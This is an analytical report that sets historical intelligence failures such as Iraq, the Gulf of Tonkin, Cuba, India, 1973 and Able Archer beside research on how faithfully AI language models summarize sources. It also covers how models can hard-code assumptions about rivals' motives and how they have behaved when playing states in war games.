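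Summaries misled officials partly because they were short, which left little room to explain doubts in the text and no room in the headline. The commission found titles that were more alarming than the text supported. Repetition was another problem. Many articles on Iraq's weapons rested on very few sources, which invited the double counting described earlier. Answers to officials' follow-up questions made this worse because they often went out in the same format as the brief, so one official's interest in Iraq could make other readers think that more intelligence was coming in. In some cases, the agencies also sent senior officials a claim but never sent the later information that undermined it.

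This matters for AI summaries because any of these faults can occur in a series of articles even when each article is accurate. But the evidence for them is narrower than for the faults in the estimate, because the commission saw only a limited selection of the briefs and the White House refused to show the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence any.

The estimate opened with its own summary, the Key Judgments. John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, conceded in 2004 that the agencies had published them without sufficient caveats. In remarks carried by PBS's *Intelligence Failures Background Report*, he said that the full text covered the doubts and dissents much more fully, but that apparently not every reader had looked at it. The full text ran to 90 pages, almost twice the usual length. The agencies admitted that they knew even less about the state of Iraq's nuclear programme than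 before the 1991 war, but only on page 13, after twice stating that Iraq was rebuilding it.

Some of the caveats disappeared through administrative confusion, and nobody seems to have decided that the conclusions deserved more certainty. Staff were already preparing an unclassified paper on Iraq for the White House when senators asked for the estimate. They worked on both at once, and in trying to make the two texts consistent, they lost phrases such as "we assess" from the Key Judgments.

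### Would candour have changed the answer?

Jervis's *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) examines American intelligence failures over Iraq and the early stages of Iran's revolution. He concludes that better work in both cases would have made the judgments "less certain" but would not have led to "fundamentally different conclusions". He also doubts that better intelligence would have led to an effective policy.

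The WMD Commission also concluded that if the agencies had openly based their estimate on Iraq's past behaviour, they would still have been wrong, but the estimate would have been "far more defensible". Saddam Hussein had destroyed his weapons but continued to obstruct inspectors as if he had not. The commissioners doubted that even careful study of Iraqi politics would have led analysts to guess this.

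Perfectly faithful summaries would therefore have removed much of the false certainty about Iraq but probably not the error. How much that would have helped depends on the readers. A government weighing an invasion might act differently if told that Iraq probably has weapons, but that the evidence is thin, than if told that Iraq has them. It might also not want to hear that the evidence is thin. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence*, an article on Jervis's book, explains that presidents need to sell their policies to the public and to sleep at night, and that they don't usually welcome an analyst's doubts. The commission had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence, so its report cannot settle whether they would have acted differently.

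The political scientist Rovner (2012) offers a rival explanation, that pressure from policymakers before the war pushed the agencies into their flawed estimates. If so, a more faithful summary would have met the same pressure. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had altered the judgments, though it granted that analysts worked in a climate that discouraged scepticism. In a reply quoted in *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Jervis argues that if pressure explained the assessments, the CIA should also have reported the link between Iraq and terrorism that the White House wanted, and it never did. That is a good argument against pressure as the main cause, but it does not rule out that pressure made caveats easier to drop.

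### Intercepts that fitted: the Gulf of Tonkin, 1964

On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the USS Maddox, an American destroyer, in the Gulf of Tonkin. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) leaves no doubt about that attack. Two days later the Maddox and another destroyer reported a second attack. President Johnson ordered the first air raids on North Vietnam, and Congress passed the resolution that let him wage the war as he saw fit.

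The second attack almost certainly never happened. James Stockdale, a navy pilot who flew over the ships that night, insisted twenty years later that there had been no boats. NSA's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* opens its chapter on the crisis with his remark.

The National Security Agency intercepted North Vietnamese messages throughout the Gulf of Tonkin episode. Its historian Robert Hanyok reviewed them in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, a 2001 study for the agency's classified journal, and found that the North Vietnamese navy had spent the night of the reported attack salvaging boats damaged two days earlier. Officials in Washington did not learn this, because the agency sent them the intercepts that seemed to show an attack and held back the rest. It also merged text from separate intercepts into a single report. *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery*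 (NSA, 2005) quotes Hanyok's conclusion that the way the agency presented its intelligence had denied officials "the complete and objective narrative".

That later NSA paper was a rebuttal by Louis Giles, the agency's policy director. He accepted that Hanyok had strengthened the case against a second attack but disputed some of his other statements. Hanyok answered him in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006). The most serious charge is that NSA officers deliberately distorted intelligence to cover up their own mistakes. Hanyok had found this, according to a press account reproduced in History News Network's *Robert J. Hanyok*.

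Condensing did a larger share of the damage here than in any of the other five cases, whatever the motive. The agency already held the evidence against an attack, and a fair summary of all its intercepts would have given officials strong grounds for doubt. The selected intercepts misled officials, and summarizing them accurately would have misled officials as badly. A model summarizing only those messages could not detect what was missing. Once someone has merged two intercepts, checking a summary against the merged report will not reveal the error.

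Good intelligence might not have kept the United States out of the war. The crews themselves had reported an attack, so officials would have had to trust the intercepts over eyewitnesses. Hanyok also describes the resolution as the charter Johnson "had wanted" for intervening in Southeast Asia, and another incident might have given him a reason to seek it.

### Rivals who should have known better: Cuba and India

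On 19 September 1962 American intelligence agencies issued an estimate on the Soviet military build-up in Cuba. They judged that Moscow was unlikely to put strategic missiles there, though they did not rule it out. The missiles were already on their way, and American spy planes photographed the sites in mid-October.

The estimators had no hard evidence of missiles when they wrote, so they reasoned about what Moscow would want. Heitchue (2022) recounts that they considered how Soviet leaders might see American attitudes, and concluded that those leaders would expect missiles in Cuba to outrage the American public and government. The case is an unusual example of mirror-imaging because the estimators did try to see the matter from Moscow's point of view. Their mistake was to assume that Khrushchev would weigh the risk as they did.

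Sherman Kent (1964), who ran the office that drafted the estimate, defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*. He argued that the estimators had reasoned soundly from what they had, and that Khrushchev had blundered by misjudging the American response. This has some merit, since Khrushchev had to withdraw the missiles from Cuba within weeks. But a forecast of a rival's intentions has to allow for the rival's mistakes. A later CIA collection, *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, ranks the episode among the greatest blunders in the history of American estimates. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, notes that Kent knew a good deal about the mental traps that catch analysts, and concludes that awareness of them is not enough.

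The U.S. Intelligence Board's *SNIE 85-3-62 on Soviet Buildup* (1962) wrongly judged that Moscow was unlikely to put missiles in Cuba, so even a perfect summary of it would have been wrong. Such a summary could still have been more useful than a bare "unlikely". The estimate said that missiles in Cuba would bring Moscow considerable military advantage. It also said that a Soviet decision to send lesser offensive weapons, such as light bombers, would depend heavily on whether Moscow thought it could do so without provoking an American military reaction. A reader who knew this could have asked how sure anyone was of what Moscow thought.

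India's nuclear tests of May 1998 are a plainer case of mirror-imaging. *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) documents how the United States had followed India's nuclear potential since the 1950s. The U.S. estimate of India's capability was about right. A year before the tests, the CIA told Congress that India could assemble a small number of weapons at short notice. It also said India had probably put off a test in 1995 because testing would damage its foreign relations and discourage foreign investment. The Washington Times' *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise* (1998) quoted the passage just after the tests had shown that these concerns would not stop India. The CIA's reasoning was reasonable, but the Hindu nationalist party that took office in March 1998 weighed those concerns against national prestige and security. The party had said in its manifesto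 that it would exercise the option of nuclear weapons.

David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, reviewed for the CIA the failure to predict India's nuclear tests. In a news conference posted by the Federation of American Scientists, he blamed an "everybody thinks like us" mindset and urged the agencies to bring in outside experts more systematically. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* blames policy officials across the government as well as analysts.

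The India case also includes evidence that nobody passed on in time. According to The EurAsian Times, a satellite picked up preparations six hours before the first explosions, but the analysts responsible were not expecting a test and did not look at the pictures until they came to work. Software that sorted images overnight might have caught the preparations, which is an argument for automated triage. Six hours' warning would have spared Washington the embarrassment of learning about the tests from the news, but it would have left very little time to talk India out of them. More faithful summaries of existing analysis would have repeated the CIA's reasoning about trade and diplomacy.

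### A theory past its date: Israel, 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, having massed their forces along the borders under cover of military training. Israel had not called up most of its reserves, and more than 2,000 of its soldiers died in the war. A commission under Shimon Agranat, the head of the Supreme Court, published its first findings the following April.

The first reason the Agranat Commission (1974) gave for the intelligence failure was a theory that Israeli military intelligence called "the conception". It held that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. The commission found that this theory was obsolete by the autumn of 1973. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, had also promised the army enough warning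 to call up its reserves, but he had no basis for that promise, according to JTA's *Nation Stunned by Agranat Committee Report Many See Elazar As Scapegoat*.

Israel had warnings before the 1973 attack, so missing facts explain little of the failure. According to Agranat Commission minutes reported by JTA, an official of the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, testified that it had received credible warnings five days before the attack but did not pass them on. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* draws on the same minutes to describe an intelligence officer who was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack. Other officers must have understood that they could be reprimanded for similar warnings. David Elazar, the chief of staff, lost his post over the failure. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*, he maintained afterwards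 that he would have mobilized sooner if he had received more of the information. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Mossad's failure to pass on its warnings lends his claim some support.

Faithful summaries could have helped here more than in Cuba or India. Unlike a country label such as "Egypt is not ready for war", the conception gave readers something to check, because it included a condition: Egypt would wait for air power. If summaries had repeated that condition each time, with the date when someone last confirmed it, readers would have had a regular reason to ask whether Egypt was still waiting. A summary that also put the Mossad's warnings beside the troop movements might have been enough to persuade Elazar, who had the authority to ask for mobilization. It would probably have had less effect on Zeira's department, which already had plenty of contrary information and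 an explanation for it.

### Answers to a loaded question: RYAN and Able Archer, 1983

The last case may not have been a serious misreading. In November 1983, NATO headquarters practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. A secret review for the American president in 1990 concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015), a Washington research group that fought for twelve years to have the review made public, takes it as proof that the war scare was real.

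In 1981, Soviet leaders began looking for signs of a surprise attack through a KGB programme called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Moscow sent KGB officers in other countries lists of signs to watch for, such as unusual activity at government buildings. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, said that officers who did not expect an attack reported the signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and that these reports then alarmed Moscow further.

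The 1990 reviewers gave weight to Gordievsky. They also cited a rise in Soviet alert levels and a suspension of air traffic during the exercise, according to The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*. American agencies had been less sure in 1983 and 1984. Their reports drew varied conclusions about Soviet anxieties, and a 1984 CIA review played down the danger.

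Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, goes further. He studies the Soviet side and finds that RYAN was nowhere near operational in November 1983 and that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance, watched Able Archer calmly. If he is right, RYAN's reports can't have brought anyone close to war that month. The alerts still need explaining, but a military may raise its readiness during a rival's exercise as a precaution, without believing an attack is coming. The case is too uncertain to count as a near-disaster caused by bad reporting.

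Gordievsky's description of the reporting can still be accurate, and checking a summary against its source reports would not catch the fault he describes. If an officer reported lit windows at a ministry but left out that he thought they were insignificant, his report contained no doubts for a summary to preserve. A summary could accurately reflect fifty such reports and still alarm its readers. To be useful to the Politburo, it would have had to include Moscow's instructions to the officers as well as their replies.

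## How faithful are AI summaries to their sources?

People wrote every summary in the six historical cases. Researchers have since measured how often language models change the meaning of a text when they shorten or reword it, mostly using news, medical records and scientific papers. None of the studies below used intelligence reports, so they are a better guide to the kinds of error an agency should expect than to how often those errors would occur.

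### One report, six changes

Suppose that the rival in the invented dispute over the strait also moves troops, and an agency issues this report:

> Satellite images from 3 May show two of the rival's brigades 40 kilometres from the strait. An agent heard from an army driver that they will stay for at least a month. We judge the rival is likely trying to gain leverage in the June talks. Our confidence is low because we have no source close to its leaders. Our navy's intelligence branch disagrees and believes the brigades have come for a yearly exercise.

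A model might plausibly shorten it to this:

> The rival is massing troops near the strait to force concessions in the June talks. Officials expect the first two brigades to stay for at least a month.

The summary reads well and gets the place, the talks and the number of brigades right. It also contains one example of each main kind of unfaithfulness:

| In the report | In the summary | Kind of change | Effect on the reader's view of the rival |
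|---|---|---|---|
| Two brigades, seen on one day | "is massing troops" | Over-generalization | A single sighting becomes a build-up that is still going on |
| "likely trying" | "to" | Hardened certainty | A probable purpose becomes a known one |
| "gain leverage" | "force concessions" | Changed emphasis | Bargaining sounds like coercion |
| An agent who heard it from a driver | "Officials expect" | Lost attribution | Hearsay sounds like a forecast, and the long stay looks planned |
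| Nothing | "the first two brigades" | Invention | The reader expects more brigades to follow |
| Low confidence, and the navy's dissent | Nothing | Omission | The reader has no reason to look for better evidence or to consider an exercise |

Someone who reads only the summary would leave almost no room for other explanations, although the word "likely" in the full report means they should leave a good deal.

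Most real summaries would contain fewer changes than this one. Nor does a summary have to be long to avoid them. The one above has 28 words, and a faithful one needs only 20 more:

> Two of the rival's brigades were near the strait on 3 May. They were likely there to gain leverage in the June talks, though our navy's analysts believe they came for a yearly exercise. Confidence in the main judgment is low because we have no source close to the rival's leaders.

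Even this version leaves out the driver's remark. Every summary omits something, so researchers who count omissions first have to decide which facts mattered.

### How researchers find the errors

The most direct method is to ask people to compare a summary with its source and mark the differences. A careful reader can notice any kind of difference, including a missing dissent, but has to read the whole source, and readers often disagree. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 129 people which of two texts sounded more certain, and the participants' agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) warn that people who pick an overall favourite may reward fluency even when a summary leaves out too much. The researchers therefore asked for separate scores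 for faithfulness, coverage, coherence and brevity.

Another method is to split the summary into single claims and check each one against the source. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) instructs checkers to cite numbered source sentences and to confirm that words such as "only" and "most" are as strong as in the original. This would expose "the first two brigades" and probably "Officials expect". It could not reveal the missing dissent, because the summary makes no claim about it.

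Claim checking also counts useful additions as errors. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) compares two models' summaries with those that doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. The earlier records supported only 18.8 per cent of the facts in the doctors' summaries, against about 65 per cent of those in the models'. The doctors may have added decisions made that day, conversations with the patient, or their own synthesis of the case, so the unsupported facts were not necessarily made up. An intelligence analyst who adds background from memory would get a similarly poor score. Still, there is some reason to define faithfulness strictly and count such additions against a summary, because the reader can't tell which statements came from the source.

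The cheapest method is an automatic judge, a language model that reads both texts and gives a verdict. Belem and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini and showed it each pair in both orders, because order can affect a model's choice. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human opinion, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual's. It is therefore a reasonable substitute for one human reader, though human readers often disagree on this question. Judges also tend to favour text that resembles their own, so Liu and colleagues ignored each model's verdict on its own summaries.

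### Invention and omission

Clinicians find omissions in AI summaries more often than inventions, although inventions get more attention. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI summaries of patients' charts in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 inventions. An earlier review of emergency department summaries written by GPT-4, a 2023 model, found omissions in 47 per cent and inventions in 42 per cent. Newer models may invent less, but the two reviews can't establish a trend because they covered different kinds of record.

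Lin and colleagues built a program to find omissions in AI summaries of patients' notes. They trained it on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences in the notes a doctor would include in a summary. For a new patient, the program picks the 100 sentences it rates most worth including, and a language model checks which of them the AI summary leaves out. In a blind test on 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, two clinicians each reviewed the program's ten strongest candidates for each summary. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten as meaningful omissions. When a language model chose the important sentences instead, the average was 3.3.

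The chart review, by comparison, found about one omission for every three summaries. The types of summary differed, but the clinicians in the blind test also had a list of possible omissions in front of them. People seem to notice far more gaps when something points to them, so a low count from unaided readers is weak evidence that a summary is complete.

An intelligence agency could train a similar program on its own archive, but the program would learn its analysts' blind spots along with their past choices about what to include. A program trained on Israeli military intelligence's archive from before October 1973 might well have rated warnings of a Syrian attack as unimportant.

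### Hardened certainty

Belem and colleagues gave models single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports and asked for a paraphrase, a news version, or a plain version for patients. They used single sentences to separate changes in certainty from changes in content. Five models, most of them small, changed the certainty of 38 to 64 per cent of the scientific paraphrases and 44 to 75 per cent of the news versions. For radiology the range was 13 to 38 per cent. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

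Larger models did better on some tasks, but none came close to preserving certainty reliably:

| Writer | News versions with changed certainty | News versions with raised certainty | Radiology paraphrases with changed certainty | Radiology paraphrases with raised certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 15% | 19% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 32% | 27% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70% | 50% | 19% | 16% |
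| Human news writers | 24% | not given | not tested | not tested |

The human figure comes from published news stories about the same findings. It is only a rough comparison, because the journalists had other information and aims. GPT-5.4's news versions are an exception to the general pattern and weakened claims about twice as often as they strengthened them. In a crisis, weakening a claim could also do harm by turning a firm warning into a vague one.

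Whole documents are closer than single sentences to what an agency would summarize. When models summarized, paraphrased or simplified 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15 to 25 per cent of the claims that the judge could match. They raised it at least three times as often as they lowered it. For full radiology reports, the share was 2 to 5 per cent. These figures are less reliable than those for single sentences, because the researchers have not fully checked the document judge against human readers.

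They also added instructions to the prompt, including one to keep the original's certainty. Together, the instructions cut the share of changed news versions from 64 to 42 per cent on average. The remaining changes raised and lowered certainty about equally often, which removes the overall bias but does not help someone reading one summary. Repeated rewriting made the problem worse in radiology, which is also relevant to how labels spread.

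Belem and colleagues suggest that radiology fared better because a model has no training data about a particular patient, whereas it has probably been trained on many general scientific claims similar to the one it is summarizing and may slip into their familiar phrasing. If that is right, a model should summarize an intercepted call between two supply officers more faithfully than a judgment about a famous leader's aims, since it has been trained on thousands of confident articles about those aims. None of these studies tested this.

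Whether a summary keeps a hedge also depends on the type of hedge. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that summarizing transcripts of Japanese health videos mainly removed conversational signs of doubt and left the formal ones more prominent. An analyst's "likely" is a formal term with a fixed meaning, so it may be more likely to survive than the "sort of" and "I suppose" of an agent or an intercepted officer. If so, models would remove more of the doubt from raw reports than from finished assessments, and someone reading an assessment based on the summarized reports would have no sign that the sources had been unsure.

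### Over-generalization

A summary can keep every "may" and "suggests" in its source and still claim too much. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for three ways a summary can broaden a conclusion. It can turn a finding about particular people into a statement about a whole category, a past result into a present fact, or a description into a recommendation. In intelligence, the same changes would turn "two brigades" into "the army", "moved" into "is moving", and "the rival has extended its exercise" into "the fleet should prepare for a longer one".

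They tested ten models on 200 abstracts and 100 full articles, and collected 4,900 summaries. Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts already had a broad conclusion of this kind. When asked simply to summarize them, ChatGPT-4o produced 65 summaries with a broad conclusion, LLaMA 3.3 70B produced 89, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40. In the main analysis, no Claude model's summaries differed significantly from the original abstracts in this respect. One LLaMA summary called a diabetes drug an effective and safe treatment option for young people. The original said only that two particular doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks.

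The human comparison came from NEJM Journal Watch, where medical experts summarize new research for other doctors. Their summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The combined odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for three of the models (GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek) as for the experts. Journal Watch sets a high standard, though, and press officers with an incentive to promote research might have done worse.

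The measure is also strict, since it counts a change from "lowered" to "lowers" even where no reader would draw a false conclusion. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the rates don't describe current ones. Two of the results about possible remedies conflict with later work. Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, whereas the instructions that Belem and colleagues tried helped somewhat. Peters and Chin-Yee also found fewer broad conclusions at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model pick the most probable next word instead of choosing partly at random. Belem and colleagues found that the same setting distorted certainty more often. The studies used different models, texts and wording, so an agency would have to test any such remedy on its own system and for more than one kind of error.

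Chatbots still make this kind of mistake when they answer questions. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, an audit by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, covers ten weeks of daily answers to 22 questions. Many of the answers were accurate, but several chatbots presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

### Lost attribution

The largest study of attribution, EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), examined answers about news. The European Broadcasting Union and 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists from the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent. Poor sourcing affected 31 per cent, inaccuracy 20 per cent and missing context 14 per cent. Gemini had significant sourcing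 problems in 72 per cent of its answers, which raised the overall rate.

Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12 per cent also had a significant problem with it. Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks. ChatGPT attributed a remark by Ukraine's economy minister to the president, although its source named the right speaker. Such errors would matter in a briefing about a rival. A president's statement commits a government in a way that a minister's remark may not, and leaders tend to give more weight to vivid words than to tables of figures.

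The assistants did worst with changing stories, complicated timelines and disputed opinions. Not counting sourcing problems, the raters found significant problems in 46 per cent of answers to "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" but only 16 per cent of those about why President Trump wanted to buy Greenland. Both questions are about a government's motives, so motives alone do not explain the difference. The Greenland story was changing less, and a crisis is more like the Yemen case.

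These figures measure finding sources as well as summarizing them, because the assistants had to find their own. A model that condenses a report already has the text. The raters also worked for the organizations whose journalism was at stake, and the study gives no error rate for human-written answers to the same questions.

The results were improving at the time. When the BBC ran a similar test in December 2024, 51 per cent of its answers had significant problems. Six months later the share had fallen to 37 per cent, even though the first test had used paid versions of three of the assistants. No 2026 repeat seems to have replaced these figures. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 results.

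### Emphasis and order

A summary can also mislead through its tone, or by drawing too much on one part of the source. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, measured both problems using 1,000 broadcast interviews and 1,000 product reviews. They used four models that were small or old even then, including GPT-3.5 Turbo.

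To measure tone, they had another model classify each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The class changed in 21.86 per cent of cases, though complete reversals were rare. In the interviews, most changes were between neutral and negative, and all four models summarised a negative interview as neutral more often than a neutral one as negative. That gives little support to the idea that models make everything sound more alarming. But three classes are a coarse measure. "Gain leverage" and "force concessions" might both count as negative, so the test could miss a change that matters a great deal to a diplomat.

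*Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) compares 27 summarization systems with human-written baselines, using labels from experts and a panel of models. Several large language models produced slanted news summaries more often than the human writers did, and the rate varied widely by model and topic.

To measure order effects, Alessa and colleagues cut each source into thirds and calculated how closely the summary resembled each one. The summary was clearly closer to the beginning than to the middle in 5.94 per cent of cases. That rate is low, and the emphasis on the beginning may be appropriate in some of these cases, since people often state their main point first.

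Liu and colleagues found a related tendency in much newer models. In all five of their collections of texts, the models followed the order of the source more closely than human writers did. This may be harmless when the source is a single well-organized assessment, but when a prompt contains forty reports, what a minister reads first could depend on the order in which someone loaded the files. The summary could also leave a fact as far down as the author had put it. A person who understood the importance of the admission on page 13 of the Iraq estimate might have moved it to the top.

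### When the sources disagree

Reports in a crisis often contradict each other, and a summary has to convey that. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, studied this problem with film reviews. In about 40 per cent of the films, critics directly contradicted each other on at least one aspect, such as the plot or the acting. Earlier research had found that summaries of such material tend to smooth over disagreement and favour the majority view. Aghaebe and colleagues found that methods that represented the disagreement reasonably well with some strong models, including GPT-5, worked much worse with other models.

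In their remedy, one program extracts each critic's opinion of each aspect. A formula then finds the overall description that differs least from all the reviews together, and a language model only puts that description into words. This made weaker models perform about as well as stronger ones.

For films, a compromise such as "mixed reviews of the plot" is fair. A compromise would be much less useful in the troop case, because there is no midpoint between a pressure campaign and a yearly exercise. The reader needs to know who holds each view and why. Counting opinions can also count the same evidence twice when several agencies rely on the same informant. A model that represents critics' views well might therefore still fail with intelligence reports unless it also tracked where each view came from.

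### Models compared with people

Since human summaries can be unfaithful too, an agency needs to know whether models do worse than the people they would replace or assist. The broadest recent comparison, by Liu and colleagues, covers Chinese fiction, science news, sets of news articles, recorded academic talks and European Union law. For each text, raters compared one human summary with five by models, without knowing which was which. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Raters ranked the human summary higher in 66 to 90 per cent of the paired comparisons, depending on the model and the type of text.

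On a five-point scale, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than AI summaries for faithfulness and coverage, a consistent but not huge lead. GPT-5.4 and Claude led on coherence. The models also preferred the human summaries when acting as judges, which is persuasive because model judges are usually biased toward AI-written text. When the researchers commissioned new human summaries that no model could have seen in training, the human lead on faithfulness and coverage grew.

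Models did better in other comparisons. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which people preferred the models' summaries, and a 2024 study that rated models about equal to professional freelancers at summarizing news. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists compared expert summaries of medical research with summaries by three models. They preferred the expert's version in 52 per cent of cases and recognized it in 64 per cent. Claude Sonnet did about as well as the experts, while GPT-4o and Llama scored significantly lower on three criteria. One specialist found GPT-4o's summary more useful than the one they thought a human had written, because GPT-4o's gave the range of doses.

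On this evidence, a careful person still writes a more faithful summary than a model in most settings, though the best models sometimes match experts. But these studies did not test people who were tired and overloaded, and a duty officer working through forty reports at three in the morning may omit more than a model does. Companies have since released stronger models, which may have narrowed the gap.

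### From published tests to secret reports

Military writers have relied on the same civilian research. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) describes a US Pacific Air Forces team that used a model to summarize incoming mission reports for commanders, which otherwise takes several people weeks. The article cites studies of news and long-document summaries, and one favourable study of summaries for defence purchasing, as evidence that models summarize well. It also warns that fabrications could be catastrophic if such summaries reach senior decision-makers during a war.

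A test on purchasing documents is weak evidence of how faithfully AI summarizes reports on an adversary's intentions, because a contract rarely contains a dissent, information from a deceptive source or a confidence level. The studies discussed here do not measure, on classified reports or any others, how often a summary preserves the distinction between "likely" and "low confidence", includes a minority agency's reasons, or reports that an agent heard something second-hand. An agency may have run such tests and kept the results secret.

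AI models might summarize intelligence assessments more faithfully than civilian documents, because the assessments use standard terms and a fixed layout that a model can learn to keep. They might also do worse, because much of an assessment's meaning lies in short phrases about sources and doubts, which are easy to cut. Declassified estimates would make poor test material, since a model has probably read them in training, along with the inquiries that explained their errors. Analysts would have to write new mock reports, mark in advance which doubts and dissents a summary must keep, and give the same reports and deadline to a model and a human editor.

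## Do AI summaries assume that a rival thinks as we do?

Intelligence reports often describe what a rival did without explaining why. Suppose an agency reports that the rival in the dispute over the strait extended its naval exercise by four days, a few hours after a minister on the other side mocked its fleet in a speech. The report gives no reason. A model might summarize it in any of these ways:

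- The rival extended its exercise by four days to gain leverage in the June talks.
- The rival extended its exercise by four days to avenge an insult.
- The rival extended its exercise by four days, hours after the minister's speech. Its reason is unknown.

The first version is mirror-imaging if the reader's own government would have wanted leverage. The second makes the opposite error by presenting wounded pride as the rival's motive. Only the third version is faithful to the report, though either motive might turn out to be the real one.

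An AI summary could attribute to a rival a motive that the reader already finds natural, and the reader would then have no reason to ask where it came from. This could happen even though a language model has no government of its own whose thinking it could project onto others. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which models played states, forecast a rival's moves or advised a government, but none tested models on summarizing intelligence reports.

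### Where the assumptions could come from

Most large models learn mainly from English text. Much of that text on Russian or Iranian strategy is by Western journalists and scholars, while officials in Moscow and Tehran keep their deliberations secret. When a model completes a sentence about why a navy extended its exercise, the most likely continuation may therefore be the explanation a Western analyst would give.

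*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives this idea some indirect support. It reports a correlation of 0.87 between models' forecasting errors and those people made before ChatGPT existed, and infers that models learned human biases from the same sources people use. But people and models could also miss the same events because those events were hard to foresee. The finding also concerns forecasting in general, not judgments of rivals' motives.

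After this first training, companies have people rate a model's answers and then train it to produce more of what they prefer. If most raters come from a few countries, their idea of a sensible explanation could become the model's default. There is some evidence that training on ratings makes models milder in a crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that when Rivera and colleagues ran war games with five models, the one without this training escalated more than the others. That result doesn't show whether raters from another country would have led the models to interpret rivals differently.

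The person making a request also influences the answer through the request's language and wording. This is much easier to test, because researchers can change the prompt and keep the model the same. Elbaum and Panter had a small model, Mistral-7B, play eight invented nations over 14 simulated days. When they added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, asking the model to write down its thoughts on de-escalation before acting, the average escalation score fell from 6.37 to 2.76. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) reports that Guey and colleagues compared 11 models in two languages on tensions between the United States and China and found geopolitical bias and framing effects. *Poli-Bias* (2026) mainly tests how models treat named countries, but it also examines whether an analysis of a conflict shifts towards the user's nationality.

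Many other studies have found bias in models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists research on bias about territorial borders, geopolitics, and the values of religious and linguistic groups. These results fit the training-text explanation, but a biased answer alone can't show whether the training text, the raters or the prompt caused the bias.

### A Russia that seemed too reasonable

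*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a war game held by the National Security Institute at George Mason University in November 2025, in which a version of ChatGPT played Russia. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform anchors in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard with an escort from the Northern Fleet, and NATO has to decide whether it is a commercial venture or a military encroachment. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries played the alliance. ChatGPT received the same deliberately incomplete information as they did and made one Russian decision each turn. The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia then judged how realistic its play had been.

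The specialists recognized much of the AI's Russia. When Norway tried to board the platform, it sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude and released staged footage of the boarding. It presented military moves as protection for "civilian research infrastructure". But the specialists found this Russia too orderly. It never made a direct nuclear threat or responded out of proportion, and it didn't use personal back channels between leaders. They said that avoiding humiliation often matters more to Moscow than avoiding material losses, and that Russian leaders tend to see hostility even in well-meant Western actions.

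The model seems to have treated a particular government as a generic rational state. Wolfe suggests that models default to rationalized, consensus-style answers because they learn from such a broad range of text. However, the prompt also penalized escalation and didn't describe Vladimir Putin's personal style. The institute would have to repeat the game without the penalty to find out how much of the restraint came from the model.

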